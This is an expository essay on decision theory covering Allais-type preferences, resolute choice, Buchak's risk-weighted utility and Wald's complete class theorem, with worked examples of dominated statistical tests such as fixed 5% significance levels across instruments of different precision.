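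Gustafsson objects to resolute choice with a dilemma, which Thornley summarised in his reply to Kendiukhov. Once the coin has landed tails, Mira either still prefers 1A or has come to prefer 1B. If she still prefers 1A, leaving the switch at B goes against her own preference. If she has come to prefer 1B, she acts sensibly, but she no longer has the preferences she was trying to defend.

Machina's agent can answer that her preferences never changed. All along, she preferred 1A when there was no coin and 1B when the coin had landed tails. This avoids the dilemma only if preferences may depend on what might have happened, and Gustafsson and Hammond deny that they may. The mathematics can't settle that disagreement. In his 1987 paper on "making book against oneself", one of the sources for the AI version of the argument, Jerry Green assumed all the other axioms and claimed to offer "only a qualified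 bolstering" of the case for independence.

### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

So far Mira has only had ways to avoid a loss. In her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak gives her a positive reason for her preferences. Under expected utility theory, an agent decides how much she wants each outcome and judges how likely it is. Buchak thinks she may also decide how much doing well in the worse states matters compared with doing well in the better ones. Mira will live through only one of the states, so she never receives the average that she is supposed to maximise. If she had thousands of similar gambles ahead of her, the average would be a good guide to her total, but she may get only one chance at a million dollars.

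Buchak's rule starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. If the weight equals the probability, the rule is expected utility. A cautious person gives uncertain improvements a weight lower than their probability. For example, suppose Mira gives a probability p the weight p / (2 − p), and her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million.

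| Gamble | Chance | Weight | Utility of prize | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1B | 0.9 | 0.818 | 1.2 | 0.982 |
| 2A | 0.5 | 0.333 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 2B | 0.45 | 0.290 | 1.2 | 0.348 |

Mira prefers 1A and 2B. The same weights and utilities, with francs in place of dollars, also produce the usual choices in Allais's own gambles. Not every cautious weighting does both. If she squared the chances, she could still choose A and D, but not 1A and 2B, because squaring shrinks both chances in the second pair by the same factor.

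An expected utility maximiser with these utilities would choose 1B, whose expected utility is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so her caution here doesn't come from placing little value on the extra $4 million. As long as the weight always rises with the chance, Buchak's rule never prefers a dominated act in a single choice. An argument from dominance can therefore count against her only if it involves a series of choices.

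Buchak compares one person's possible futures to the members of a population. Someone who prefers an equal society to a richer but unequal one isn't miscalculating, and Mira may likewise care about how her outcomes are spread across the states. The comparison is imperfect because the poor in an unequal society really exist, whereas at most one of Mira's possible futures will happen.

A series of choices can cost her much more than a penny. If Mira looks ahead and can't keep to a plan, declining the lock is worth 0.333 to her, because she will end up with 2A. Locking the switch is worth slightly more, even if it lowers her chance of $5 million from 45% to 43.5%, so she would accept the lower chance. That costs her $75,000 on average, and she could have kept the full 45% by leaving the switch alone. To avoid this loss, she needs to combine Buchak's rule with Machina's or McClennen's view of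 plans.

### Growth rates over many bets

Kendiukhov thinks that agents of this kind already exist in theory. He draws on ergodicity economics, in which the physicist Ole Peters recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of one's wealth. For example, a bet might raise your wealth by 50% on heads and cut it by 40% on tails. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so anyone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose about 5% a round in the long run. An agent following Peters's rule would therefore refuse the bet.

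According to Kendiukhov, someone who follows this rule is resolute, because she evaluates the whole series of bets at once and sticks to the result. She values gambles by the logarithm of wealth when gains multiply and by wealth itself when they add. Since how she values a gamble depends on the process it belongs to, he concludes that she violates independence without being exploitable.

Kendiukhov's critics in the comments doubt that his growth-maximising agent violates independence. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of her final wealth would also refuse the bet, and she maximises expected utility. Kendiukhov replies that the two agents behave differently when gains are additive. One critic answers that over a long series of bets that are small compared with her wealth, the logarithmic agent behaves almost as if her utility were wealth itself, and that if the bets are large, her caution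 is better for growing her wealth. Another notes that anyone who satisfies independence also keeps to her plans. To show that the growth rule supports resolute choice, Kendiukhov would need a case where an agent who follows the rule keeps to a plan that she would abandon if she chose afresh.

The approach also has trouble with the Allais choices themselves. Kendiukhov defends them by saying that someone with a large safety net can take more risk with the rest. A commenter points out that people usually do the opposite. In Allais's first pair, tickets 12 to 100 provide a safety net of 100 million francs, and people play safe. They gamble in the second pair, where those tickets pay nothing. In a sequel, *The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, Kendiukhov makes the more modest claim that rejecting independence does not by itself make an agent inconsistent. Machina and McClennen had already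 made a good case for this without using growth rates.

### Whether certainty is worth paying for

A simpler defence of Mira is that she values certainty, and 1A is certain. Yudkowsky agrees that certainty helps people plan, but says this benefit should grow smoothly as the chance approaches 100% instead of jumping at the end. In his example, Mira has only a minute before she plays, too little time to make plans. She might enjoy feeling certain during that minute. He accepts that people can value such feelings, but doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a chance at $5 million.

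People may choose 1A because they want to avoid the chance of receiving nothing, rather than because they value certainty. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) found in laboratory experiments that people dislike the prospect of receiving nothing, while the evidence for a special attraction to certainty was "weak to nonexistent". The two explanations are easy to confuse in Yudkowsky's gambles, because 1A is both the only certain option and the only one that can't leave Mira with nothing.

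Thornley offers an explanation that leaves the axiom intact. Getting nothing feels worse to someone who turned down a sure $1 million, and getting nothing with that disappointment is a different outcome from just getting nothing. Suppose again that Mira's utilities are 1 for $1 million and 1.2 for $5 million. If she maximises expected utility, she will choose 1A when the disappointment lowers her utility by more than 0.8, which is a large loss. If her utility for $5 million is only 1.12, a loss of 0.08 is enough. She might then pay to lock the switch at B without following a dominated strategy, because the lock spares her the regret of having chosen to leave it there.

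This reply creates a problem because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over her outcomes. One of Mira's outcomes is now "nothing, after turning down a sure million", so she has to rank a lottery that guarantees this outcome, even though it involves no sure million to turn down. Kendiukhov objects more broadly that if we may redescribe outcomes whenever someone seems to break independence, the axiom forbids nothing and can't be used to criticise anyone.

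That would be true if the redescriptions had no other consequences, but whether disappointment explains the choices can be tested. One commenter proposed having people play Allais's gambles for a charity and never learn the result. They could not be disappointed, so if they still chose A and D, disappointment would not explain their choices. Thornley knew of no such study. Another commenter said he would still choose A and D for a charity that badly needed the money, but B and D if the prizes were $10 and $50 for a friend.

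## Statistical procedures and Wald's complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from a decision that someone already faces and compares all the available strategies. It needs no opponent, whereas Mira loses her pennies only if somebody offers her the switch, and Ben and Nora lose money only if a bookmaker offers them bets. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an expected utility maximiser could have chosen any strategy that no other strategy dominates. Yudkowsky relied on this theorem for the step to expected utility.

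### A risk function for every tool

Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the example of a buyer who receives a lot of manufactured goods. Inspecting every item would cost too much, so she has to accept or reject the whole lot on the basis of a sample. Here is a small version with invented numbers:

- **States.** The lot is good (10% of the items are defective) or bad (60% are).
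- **Observations.** She inspects one item, which is sound or defective.
- **Acts.** She accepts the lot or rejects it.
- **Loss.** She loses 10 if she accepts a bad lot or rejects a good one, and nothing otherwise. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

A procedure's *risk* in a state is its expected loss in that state over the possible observations. Suppose the buyer accepts the lot only if the item is sound. If the lot is good, she wrongly rejects it with probability 0.1, so her risk is 1. If it is bad, she wrongly accepts it with probability 0.4, so her risk is 4. These two numbers make up the procedure's *risk function*.

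| Procedure | Risk if good | Risk if bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 |
| Always reject | 10 | 0 |
| Accept only if the item is sound | 1 | 4 |
| Accept only if the item is defective | 9 | 6 |
| Ignore the item and toss a coin | 5 | 5 |

The procedure "accept only after a sound item" dominates both procedures below it in the table. Statisticians call a procedure *admissible* if no other procedure dominates it, and the first three in the table are admissible.

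The risks of the buyer's procedure don't depend on whether she got it from Bayes's theorem, a textbook or a hunch. Any procedure that turns data into an act, an estimate or a verdict has a risk function, provided that we can specify the probability of the data in each state and the loss from each error. If the procedure gives verdicts and every wrong verdict has a loss of 1, its risk is its error rate. If it gives estimates, the loss might be the squared error. Wald remarked that until about ten years earlier, statistical theory had been largely confined to testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, with all the data collected in one stage. His theory also covers other kinds of decisions, as well as plans for when to stop collecting data.

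Whether a tool is dominated depends on the loss function. Ben's credences, for example, were dominated under squared error but not under absolute error.

### Why the coin matters

Demski illustrates the theorem with four acts, two states and no observations. Three of the acts each dominate the fourth, so we can leave it out. The other three have utilities (1, 10), (2, 2) and (10, 1) in the first and second states. Neither (1, 10) nor (10, 1) dominates (2, 2), since each is worse in one state. But nobody who maximises expected utility would choose (2, 2). Its expected utility is always 2, while those of the other two acts add up to 11 whatever probabilities she gives the states, so at least one of them is 5.5 or more.

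No prior can justify the act worth (2, 2), though neither of the other two acts dominates it. But the agent can also toss a fair coin to choose between those two, which gives her an expected utility of 5.5 in either state. The act worth (2, 2) is therefore dominated once we count such *randomised* strategies as available.

Demski likes this argument because it shows the agent's mistake by giving her a better option. However, the option is better only on average over coin flips. If the first state is true and the coin picks the first act, she gets 1, when she would have got 2 without the coin. In Wald's theory, one option dominates another if its *expected* result is at least as good in every state and better in some.

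### The proof

If there are finitely many states, observations and acts, every admissible procedure minimises expected loss under some prior. Such a procedure is called a *Bayes procedure* for that prior.

1. Represent each procedure as a point whose coordinates are its risks in the various states. With two states the points lie on a sheet of paper, and with *n* states they lie in a space of *n* dimensions.
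2. If the agent follows one procedure with probability *t* and another with probability 1 − *t*, her risks are the weighted averages of theirs. So the set of attainable points contains the whole line between any two of its members, which makes it *convex*. Only finitely many procedures involve no randomising, and mixing them fills a solid shape with flat sides.
3. Take an admissible procedure, at the point *s*. Consider every point that would be an improvement on *s*, meaning that it is no higher in any coordinate and lower in at least one. These points also form a convex set. None of them is attainable, or *s* would not be admissible.
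4. Two convex sets with no point in common can be separated by a flat surface, called a hyperplane (a straight line if there are two states). So there are coefficients, one for each state and not all zero, for which the weighted sum of the risks is at least some number *c* at every attainable point and at most *c* at every improvement on *s*. At *s* itself the sum is exactly *c*, because *s* is attainable and there are improvements as close to it as we like.
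5. No coefficient is negative. If one were, we could lower the risk in that state as far as we liked and still have an improvement on *s*, but the weighted sum would rise above *c*.
6. Divide the coefficients by their total, so that they add up to 1. They are now a prior, and the weighted sum is expected loss. No attainable point has a lower expected loss than *s*, so *s* is Bayes for this prior.

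In the buyer's problem, accepting a lot only after a sound item is a Bayes rule when the prior probability of a bad lot is between 1/7 and 9/13. Below 1/7 she would do better to accept every lot, and above 9/13 to reject every lot.

The prior can also be inferred from how much extra risk the agent accepts in one state to reduce her risk in another. The lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory* describe the slope of the attainable set as the rate of this trade-off. If the buyer switches from accepting after a sound item to always rejecting, she reduces her risk with a bad lot by 4 and raises it with a good lot by 9. The switch leaves her expected risk unchanged if a bad lot is 9/4 times as probable as a good one, so that the probability of a bad lot is 9/13.

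The proof in the other direction is shorter, but it requires a prior with full support. Suppose a procedure is Bayes for such a prior and another procedure dominates it. The second procedure has lower risk in at least one state, which has positive probability, and no higher risk in any other. Its expected loss is therefore lower, which contradicts the assumption that the first procedure is Bayes. Without full support, the argument fails because the second procedure may have lower risk only in states with zero probability, as with the street vendor who left her awning at home because she was certain it wouldn't rain.

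A set of procedures is a *complete class* if every procedure outside it is dominated by one inside it. In finite problems, the Bayes procedures form a complete class. A procedure that isn't Bayes for any prior is inadmissible, so something dominates it. Because the attainable set is bounded and includes its boundary, some admissible procedure dominates it, and that procedure must be Bayes. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved a slightly weaker result, in which for each procedure outside the class, some member is at least as good in every state. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, dealt specifically with the finite case.

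### A forecaster who always says zero

Demski originally claimed that a procedure is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for a prior with full support. In a comment on his post, Jessica Taylor gave a counterexample. A forecaster announces a probability *p* that a coin will land heads, and the penalty is squared error: (1 − *p*)² if the coin lands heads and *p*² if it lands tails. Announcing zero is admissible, because every other forecast has a higher penalty if the coin lands tails. But since squared error is a proper scoring rule, announcing zero is Bayes only for a prior that is certain of tails, and such a prior does not have full support.

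The proof allows each coefficient to be zero or positive. Here the coefficient for heads must be zero, because the edge of the attainable set curves to become parallel to an axis at the forecaster's point. Demski conceded the error and revised the theorem to say that a procedure is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for some prior. This is still wrong, because his proof establishes only that admissible procedures are Bayes, and the vendor's awning is a counterexample to the converse.

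Demski suspected that his original claim might hold when there are finitely many acts, but did not know how to prove it. A textbook by David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick already contained the answer. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, restate Blackwell and Girshick's theorem: if there are finitely many states and every procedure is a mixture of finitely many basic ones, each admissible procedure is Bayes for some prior with full support. So Demski's original "if and only if" is correct when there are finitely many states, observations and acts.

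This theorem doesn't apply to Taylor's forecaster because she can announce any of infinitely many numbers. If she had to choose from 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, announcing 0 would be Bayes for anyone who gave heads a probability of up to 0.05, since the expected loss would be no greater than from announcing 0.1.

### A prior that the agent does not hold

The theorem guarantees that some prior fits an admissible procedure, but not that the agent has this prior or used it to choose the procedure. Suppose the buyer is 99% sure that the lot is bad but accepts it regardless of what she finds when she inspects an item. By her own probabilities, she expects to lose 9.9, whereas she would expect to lose only 0.1 if she rejected the lot. Her procedure is still admissible, because no other procedure does as well if the lot is good. It is the Bayes procedure for someone who is confident that the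 lot is good.

Taylor raised a related objection after Demski pointed out that the states in the proof could be replaced by people. The acts are then collective decisions, and a decision is admissible if no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another. By the same proof, each admissible decision maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, with the weights in place of the prior. This is close to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Taylor replied that people can reach such decisions in other ways. In Nash bargaining, for example, they maximise the *product* of their gains. An observer can afterwards find weights that fit the result, but the weights played no part in producing it. She added that the same criticism applies to Bayesianism, and Demski basically agreed.

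Suppose a buyer rejects priors altogether and uses the *minimax* rule, which Wald also studied, to make her highest risk as low as possible. She follows the inspection with probability 10/13 and rejects the lot outright with probability 3/13, so her risk is about 3.08 in both states. This procedure is still Bayes for a prior that gives a bad lot a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69.

Now suppose that her loss from rejecting a good lot is 20 instead of 10. The minimax rule gives a different mixture, which is Bayes only for a prior of 9/11, or about 0.82. The prior that fits her choice has changed because the stakes have, although she has learned nothing about the lot. An observer can describe her as maximising expected utility in each problem taken alone, but not with the same beliefs in both. To criticise her for this, he would have to look for a dominated strategy in the two problems combined.

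### Infinitely many states

In many statistical problems, the unknown quantity can be any number on a continuous scale, and the simple connection between admissible and Bayes procedures no longer holds. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) surveys the attempts to restore it.

In the standard example, someone takes one reading from an instrument whose errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and uses it as her estimate. Under squared error, her risk is 1 whatever the true value is. No other estimate dominates this one, but it isn't Bayes for any prior. If her prior is a normal curve with mean 0 and variance *K*, the Bayes estimate is *K*/(*K* + 1) times the reading, and its expected loss is also *K*/(*K* + 1), which is less than 1. With *K* = 9, she would multiply the reading by 0.9. This gives her a lower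 risk than the plain reading if the true value is within about 4.4 of zero, and a higher one if it is further away.

One way to repair the connection is to allow limits of Bayes procedures. As *K* grows, the Bayes estimate approaches the plain reading. Under fairly strong conditions on the loss and the data, every admissible procedure is such a limit. But a limit of Bayes procedures can itself be dominated. Charles Stein showed this for estimating several quantities at once, where some estimators that shrink the readings do better than the readings themselves.

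Another repair uses an *improper prior*, which spreads its weight evenly over the whole number line. The plain reading minimises expected loss under this prior. However, the total weight is infinite, so the weights aren't probabilities, and reasoning with them leads to paradoxes. Jerome Sacks and later statisticians proved that for certain widely used families of probability distributions, every admissible estimator is Bayes for some prior, if improper priors are allowed.

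Wald kept ordinary priors and restricted the problems instead. In one of his theorems, the possible states fill a bounded region that includes its edges, and the probabilities of the data vary continuously with the state. The instrument example falls outside his conditions because the true value can be arbitrarily large. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, an article with the same title as his later book, Wald (1949) treats discrete and continuous data separately because he found no simple way to combine them.

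Later theorems cover general problems by allowing a wider range of priors. David Heath and William Sudderth used priors that obey the addition rule for finitely many events but not necessarily for infinitely many, as de Finetti and Savage had allowed. They proved that if losses are bounded and procedures can be mixed, a procedure is Bayes for such a prior exactly when no other procedure beats it by some fixed margin in every state. Duanmu and Roy removed the bound on losses by allowing *infinitesimals*, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number. Duanmu and colleagues then proved that, in any problem where procedures can be mixed, a procedure is admissible exactly when it is Bayes among the ordinary procedures for a prior that gives every state positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight.

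This theorem also covers Taylor's forecaster. If heads has an infinitesimal probability ε, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty would be ε, but she can announce only ordinary numbers. Announcing an ordinary *p* above zero instead of zero raises her expected penalty by *p*² − 2ε*p*, which is positive because *p* is greater than 2ε. Zero is therefore her best forecast.

None of these results guarantees that an admissible procedure exists. In another of Duanmu and Roy's examples, the agent must pick a number that is greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and loses that amount. Whatever she picks, half of it would have been better. Every strategy open to her is dominated, so picking a dominated one can't by itself show that she chose badly. Even where admissible procedures exist, it can be hard to tell whether a particular procedure is admissible. Statisticians have spent decades studying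 the Graybill–Deal estimator, which combines samples from two sources with unknown precision. Duanmu and colleagues proved that it is admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators, which leaves open whether an estimator outside that class dominates it.

### What Wald takes for granted

The finite theorem assumes three things about the agent.

Wald's theorem assumes that the decision-maker already has a numerical loss for each act in each state. Because these losses encode her utilities, the theorem derives a prior but no utility function.

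The agent must also be able to compare any two acts once the state is known. Wald assumes that, given the true distribution of the data, either one decision is preferred to the other or neither is. His numerical loss function excludes decisions the agent can't compare, which "neither" might otherwise include, because two losses are either equal or one is larger. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents who can't compare some acts even when they know the state.

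Finally, Mira must judge a gamble with known chances by its expected utility. After the Allais choices, this premise matters most. If the middle act in Demski's example were worth (4.5, 4.5), Mira could have 4.5 for certain, or toss a coin between the other two acts and get 1 or 10 with equal chances. Wald would value the coin toss at 5.5 in each state, so it would dominate the certain 4.5. By Buchak's rule, with the weights used earlier, a one-half chance has a weight of one third, so the coin toss is worth 1 + 9/3 = 4 and Mira prefers the certain 4.5.

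Her strategy is dominated in Wald's sense, but she can reply that this sense of dominance assumes what she denies. If the result of the coin toss is part of the state, the toss doesn't leave her better off in every state. The theorem shows that someone who already maximises expected utility when the chances are known must act as if she had probabilities when they are unknown. It gives someone who rejects expected utility for known chances no reason to accept it.

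### Wald's theorem or Savage's

These premises led a critic of Yudkowsky's argument to recommend Savage's theorem, which assumes neither utilities nor probabilities. The critic objected that the complete class theorem can't be the foundation of probability because it begins with expected values. He suspected that it proves only that someone who already accepts utility and something very like probability must accept probability itself. The reply was that Savage's theorem will not persuade anyone who doubts that preferences must form a complete ranking, whereas a coherence theorem is relevant to anyone who would rather have more apples than fewer.

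The critic is right about the premises, and wanting more apples is not enough to replace them. If the agent cares only about apples, she has a complete ranking of results in each state, but that ranking doesn't determine whether she prefers two apples to a coin toss between one and ten. That depends on her attitude to risk, and Wald's theorem assumes a particular one. But Wald's theorem does provide a penalty for agents who accept its premises, which Savage's theorem doesn't provide for breaking its axioms, because it shows that another available strategy is one they should regard as better.

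In a later edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) described his statistics, which was based on personal probabilities, as a natural late development of the ideas of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who judged procedures by how often they lead to error. He thought the analysis of admissibility led from their view to his, though he acknowledged that this was controversial.

### Demski's sketch of a theorem with fewer assumptions

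Demski accepts that an argument for probability should not start from probabilities, and he sketches how to remove them. He starts with the *likelihoods*, the probabilities of the data in each state. If the description of a state includes observation errors, the state determines what the agent will observe, so every likelihood is 0 or 1. He says this does not limit what the theory can express.

Including the item in the state limits what dominance can rule out. The buyer's problem now has four states, since a good or bad lot can come with a sound or defective item. Suppose she gives each a probability of one quarter. Whichever item she sees, a good lot and a bad lot are then equally probable, so every procedure has an expected loss of 5. Every procedure is therefore Bayes for a prior with full support, and so admissible. Two of these procedures, tossing a coin and accepting the lot only after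 a defective item, were dominated before. To rule them out again, she would have to judge some of the four states more probable than others, and dominance can't provide that judgement.

Next, Demski replaces the numerical loss with a ranking of options within each state, and applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to get utilities. He hopes to do this without assuming all of their axioms. By treating coin tosses as part of the state, he expects to derive independence from admissibility, because any violation could then be "undone by a pareto improvement", his term for a dominating strategy. He would replace the continuity axiom with a theorem by Marcus Pivato, although this means allowing some utilities to be infinite. The coins would then replace the known probabilities in randomised strategies.

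Demski presented this as a brief sketch and said he was preparing a detailed version. A reader later asked him how independence follows, and it doesn't seem to follow from admissibility alone. When the coin is part of the state, tossing it gives Mira 1 in some states and 10 in others, which does not dominate a certain 4.5. Her plan of moving the switch to B and leaving it there is also undominated, although the preferences that lead her to it violate independence. Pivato's theorem would help if her preferences were *separable*, meaning that how she ranks the results in some states doesn't depend on what she would get in the others. But separability across the results of a coin toss is very close to the independence axiom, and Mira rejects both for the same reason.

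## Two standard statistical tools that are dominated

Scientists often test every hypothesis at the 5% level, regardless of how good their data are, and estimate each of several unknown quantities by averaging its measurements. Both practices can be dominated in Wald's sense, and in both cases a statistician can write down the better procedure.

### A 5% test on two instruments

A chemist wants to know whether an alloy contains a trace metal. The true concentration is either 0, which is her *null hypothesis*, or 1. She tosses a fair coin to choose between two instruments, then takes one reading. Both instruments have normally distributed errors, with a standard error of 1 on the noisy one and 1/4 on the precise one. The two hypotheses are therefore 1 standard error apart on the noisy instrument and 4 apart on the precise one.

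A *false positive* is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a *false negative* is failing to reject a false one. By the usual convention, the chemist fixes the probability of a false positive, called the *level* of the test, at 5%, and then makes false negatives as rare as she can. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so she rejects the null hypothesis when the reading is more than 1.645 standard errors above 0. If the concentration is 1, she detects the metal with the noisy instrument only when the reading is more than 0.645 standard errors above its mean, so she misses it 74% of the time. With the precise instrument, she misses it only when the reading is at least 2.355 standard errors below its mean, which happens 0.9% of the time.

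She could instead use the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability density of the reading if the concentration is 1, divided by its density if the concentration is 0. If the two concentrations are *d* standard errors apart and the reading is *z* standard errors above 0, the ratio is exp(*dz* − *d*²/2). If she rejects the null hypothesis when the ratio is above 2.46, whichever instrument she uses, her cut-off for *z* is (ln 2.46)/*d* + *d*/2, which is 0.90 + 0.50 = 1.40 on the noisy instrument and 0.225 + 2 = 2.225 on the precise one.

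| Rule | Instrument | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% level | Noisy | 5.0% | 74.0% |
| 5% level | Precise | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 5% level | Average | 5.0% | 37.5% |
| Ratio above 2.46 | Noisy | 8.1% | 65.5% |
| Ratio above 2.46 | Precise | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| Ratio above 2.46 | Average | 4.7% | 34.7% |

The ratio rule makes fewer errors on average whether the concentration is 0 or 1, so it strictly dominates the 5% rule. Any threshold from 2.4 to 2.8, not just 2.46, beats the 5% rule at both concentrations.

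The gain is possible because she exchanges one error for the other at different rates on the two instruments. When she moves a cut-off slightly, the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is the number of false negatives she avoids for each extra false positive. At the 5% cut-off, this ratio is 3.14 on the noisy instrument and 0.24 on the precise one. She can therefore allow slightly more false positives on the noisy instrument, avoiding 3.14 false negatives for each, and remove the same number on the precise instrument, adding only 0.24 false negatives for each. She has made the same mistake as Alice, who valued an orange at four apples in one trade and at two in another. If she uses the same likelihood-ratio threshold for both instruments, the rates are equal and she can't improve her results this way.

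The alloy and the consequences of each kind of error are the same with both instruments. The 5% rule would be consistent only if a false positive, relative to a false negative, mattered thirteen times as much on the noisy instrument as on the precise one.

### Measuring the inconsistency

A graph with false positives on one axis and false negatives on the other can show each test as a point, with curves joining tests that the chemist considers equally good. According to Lindley's *The Distinction between Inference and Decision* (1977), an argument that he and Savage developed in 1955 implies that these curves must be parallel straight lines. If she is indifferent between two tests, she should also be indifferent between either test and a coin toss that decides which one to use, and the error rates of the coin toss are at the midpoint of the straight line between the two tests. The slope of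 the lines is her rate of exchange between false positives and false negatives. Someone who uses the 5% level for every instrument has a different slope for each one.

The premise about coin tosses is a form of the independence axiom, and the statistician Allan Birnbaum rejected it. He was indifferent between error rates of (10%, 0%) and (0%, 10%), but preferred (5%, 5%) to both. Lindley replied with an example in which an observation can be 0, 1 or 2. The probabilities of these values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0 under one hypothesis, and 0, 0.1 and 0.9 under the other. An observation of 1 is equally probable under both, so it favors neither. To get Birnbaum's preferred error rates, a statistician who observes 1 has to toss a coin to decide which hypothesis to reject. Lindley found it surprising that anyone would prefer evidence that includes an irrelevant coin toss. Birnbaum's preferences resemble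 those of the mother who would rather flip a coin than choose which child gets the treat, but she can appeal to fairness to her children, a reason that doesn't apply to hypotheses.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, turned such preferences into bets. Suppose a statistician considers both errors equally bad and always prefers to test at the 5% level. On an instrument with a standard error of 1, switching to a 10% test would raise her false positive rate by 5 percentage points and lower her false negative rate by 13. She turns it down, which makes sense only if she gives the null hypothesis a probability of at least 0.72. On an instrument with a standard error of 2, switching to a 1% test would lower her false positive rate by 4 points and raise her false negative rate by about 9. She turns that down too, which makes sense only if the probability is at most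 0.70. No probability satisfies both conditions, and a bookmaker who trades with her on the terms these preferences imply can guarantee her a loss.

Schervish and colleagues measure the inconsistency by dividing her sure loss by the money she must set aside to cover each bet separately. The two trades above cost her 2.4 cents per dollar. To find the worst case, they calculate the prior probability of the null hypothesis that makes each 5% test a Bayes procedure, which is 0.7586 for the first instrument and 0.6676 for the second. If *p* is the larger number and *q* the smaller, the highest possible rate of loss is (*p* − *q*)/(1 + *p* − *q*), or 8.3 cents per dollar. The chemist's two instruments differ more, and her 5% tests fit priors of 0.759 and 0.195, so by the same formula she could lose 36 cents per dollar.

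They found the same fault in minimax estimation. The prior that fits the procedure changes with the sample size, just as it changed with the stakes for the buyer who used the minimax rule. Suppose a statistician estimates a proportion from either one or four trials under squared error. With *X* successes, the minimax estimates are (0.5 + *X*)/2 for one trial and (1 + *X*)/6 for four. If four-trial problems come up ten times as often as one-trial problems, she could lower her total risk, whatever the true proportion, by using (1.3 + *X*)/3.6 for one trial and (0.8 + *X*)/5.6 for four.

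The criticism does not extend to every fixed-level test. Scientists often test whether a concentration is 0 against the alternative that it is any other value. Schervish and colleagues proved that trades of this kind can't guarantee a loss for someone who uses the standard two-sided test at 5% on every instrument. No instrument can distinguish 0 from a value extremely close to it, so a trade that lowers her risk when the true value is 0 must raise her risk when the value is almost 0, and vice versa. So no such trade makes her lose in every state. But her preferences fit only strange priors, which put all their weight on 0, on values closer to 0 than any positive number, and on values beyond every finite bound. Under such a prior, a two-sided test at 1% or 50% is as good as one at 5%, so she still has no reason to choose 5%.

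### Conditioning on the instrument used

The two-instrument example goes back to Cox (1958), *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*. Cox kept the average false positive rate across the two instruments at 5% and looked for the test with the fewest false negatives. If one instrument is far more precise than the other, the best cut-offs are about 1.28 standard errors on the noisy instrument and 5 on the precise one. This test makes almost no errors on the precise instrument, so it can allow more false positives on the noisy one. If the hypotheses are one standard error apart on the noisy instrument, raising its false positive rate from 5% to nearly 10% reduces its false negatives from 74% to 61%.

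Cox nevertheless recommended using 1.64 on both. He thought the better test was fine for someone who only wants a rule with good long-run properties, but "surely no good" for learning from the data at hand. Under that test, a chemist who used the noisy instrument would treat her reading as stronger evidence because she might have used the other one. Since the choice of instrument is independent of the concentration, Cox wanted her to calculate error rates only for the instrument she used. Statisticians call this *conditioning* on an *ancillary statistic*, a part of the data whose probabilities don't depend on the unknown quantity.

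An example in Lindley's paper supports Cox on this point. A reading is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 under one hypothesis, and anywhere between 0.9 and 1.9 under the other. A test that rejects the first hypothesis above 0.95 has both error rates at 5%. Because these rates are fixed before the reading, they are the same for 0.99 and 1.01, which both lead to rejection. But 0.99 is equally probable under both hypotheses, while 1.01 is impossible under the first.

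A defender of the 5% rule who takes Cox's line concedes that the rule does worse in the long run. Another laboratory with the same instruments and the threshold of 2.46 will have fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. Cox's line also gives no reason to choose 5%. Someone using the noisy instrument can have false positive and false negative rates of 5% and 74%, or of 8.1% and 65.5%. Conditioning on the instrument determines which error rates she calculates, but it gives her no reason to prefer one pair, since neither is better in every state.

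The chemist can also satisfy Cox without following a dominated strategy. His more powerful test is objectionable because its cut-off on the noisy instrument depends on the other instrument, since he chose the cut-offs together to make the average 5%. If the chemist sets a likelihood-ratio threshold of 2.46, based on how bad each error would be and what she knew beforehand, she will use a cut-off of 1.40 on the noisy instrument even if the precise one does not exist. Cox observed that methods based only on the likelihood ratio avoid the difficulty, because the ratio is the same with or without conditioning.

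Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, tries to persuade scientists who don't bet, don't use priors and don't want to toss coins. He adds up the risks of tests on different samples. Suppose the chemist takes one reading on each instrument and tests each separately. The 5% rule gives an expected 0.10 false positives if the null hypothesis is true, or 0.75 false negatives if it is false. The ratio rule lowers these to 0.094 and 0.693. Malinsky argues that classical statisticians already prefer the lower risk function for a single sample, and that they should also prefer it for the total.

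His argument requires that both tests concern the same hypothesis. Suppose she tests one alloy on the noisy instrument and an unrelated alloy on the precise one. There are now four possible states. In the state where the first alloy is free of the metal and the second contains it, she expects 0.06 errors from the 5% rule and 0.12 from the ratio rule. No procedure dominates the 5% rule here, because it is the Bayes procedure for someone who gives the null hypothesis a probability of 0.759 for the first alloy and 0.195 for the second. A scientist who uses 5% for every question she studies is therefore not necessarily following a dominated strategy. But to justify her tests by expected utility, she would need stakes or prior probabilities that happened to match the precision of her instruments in every study.

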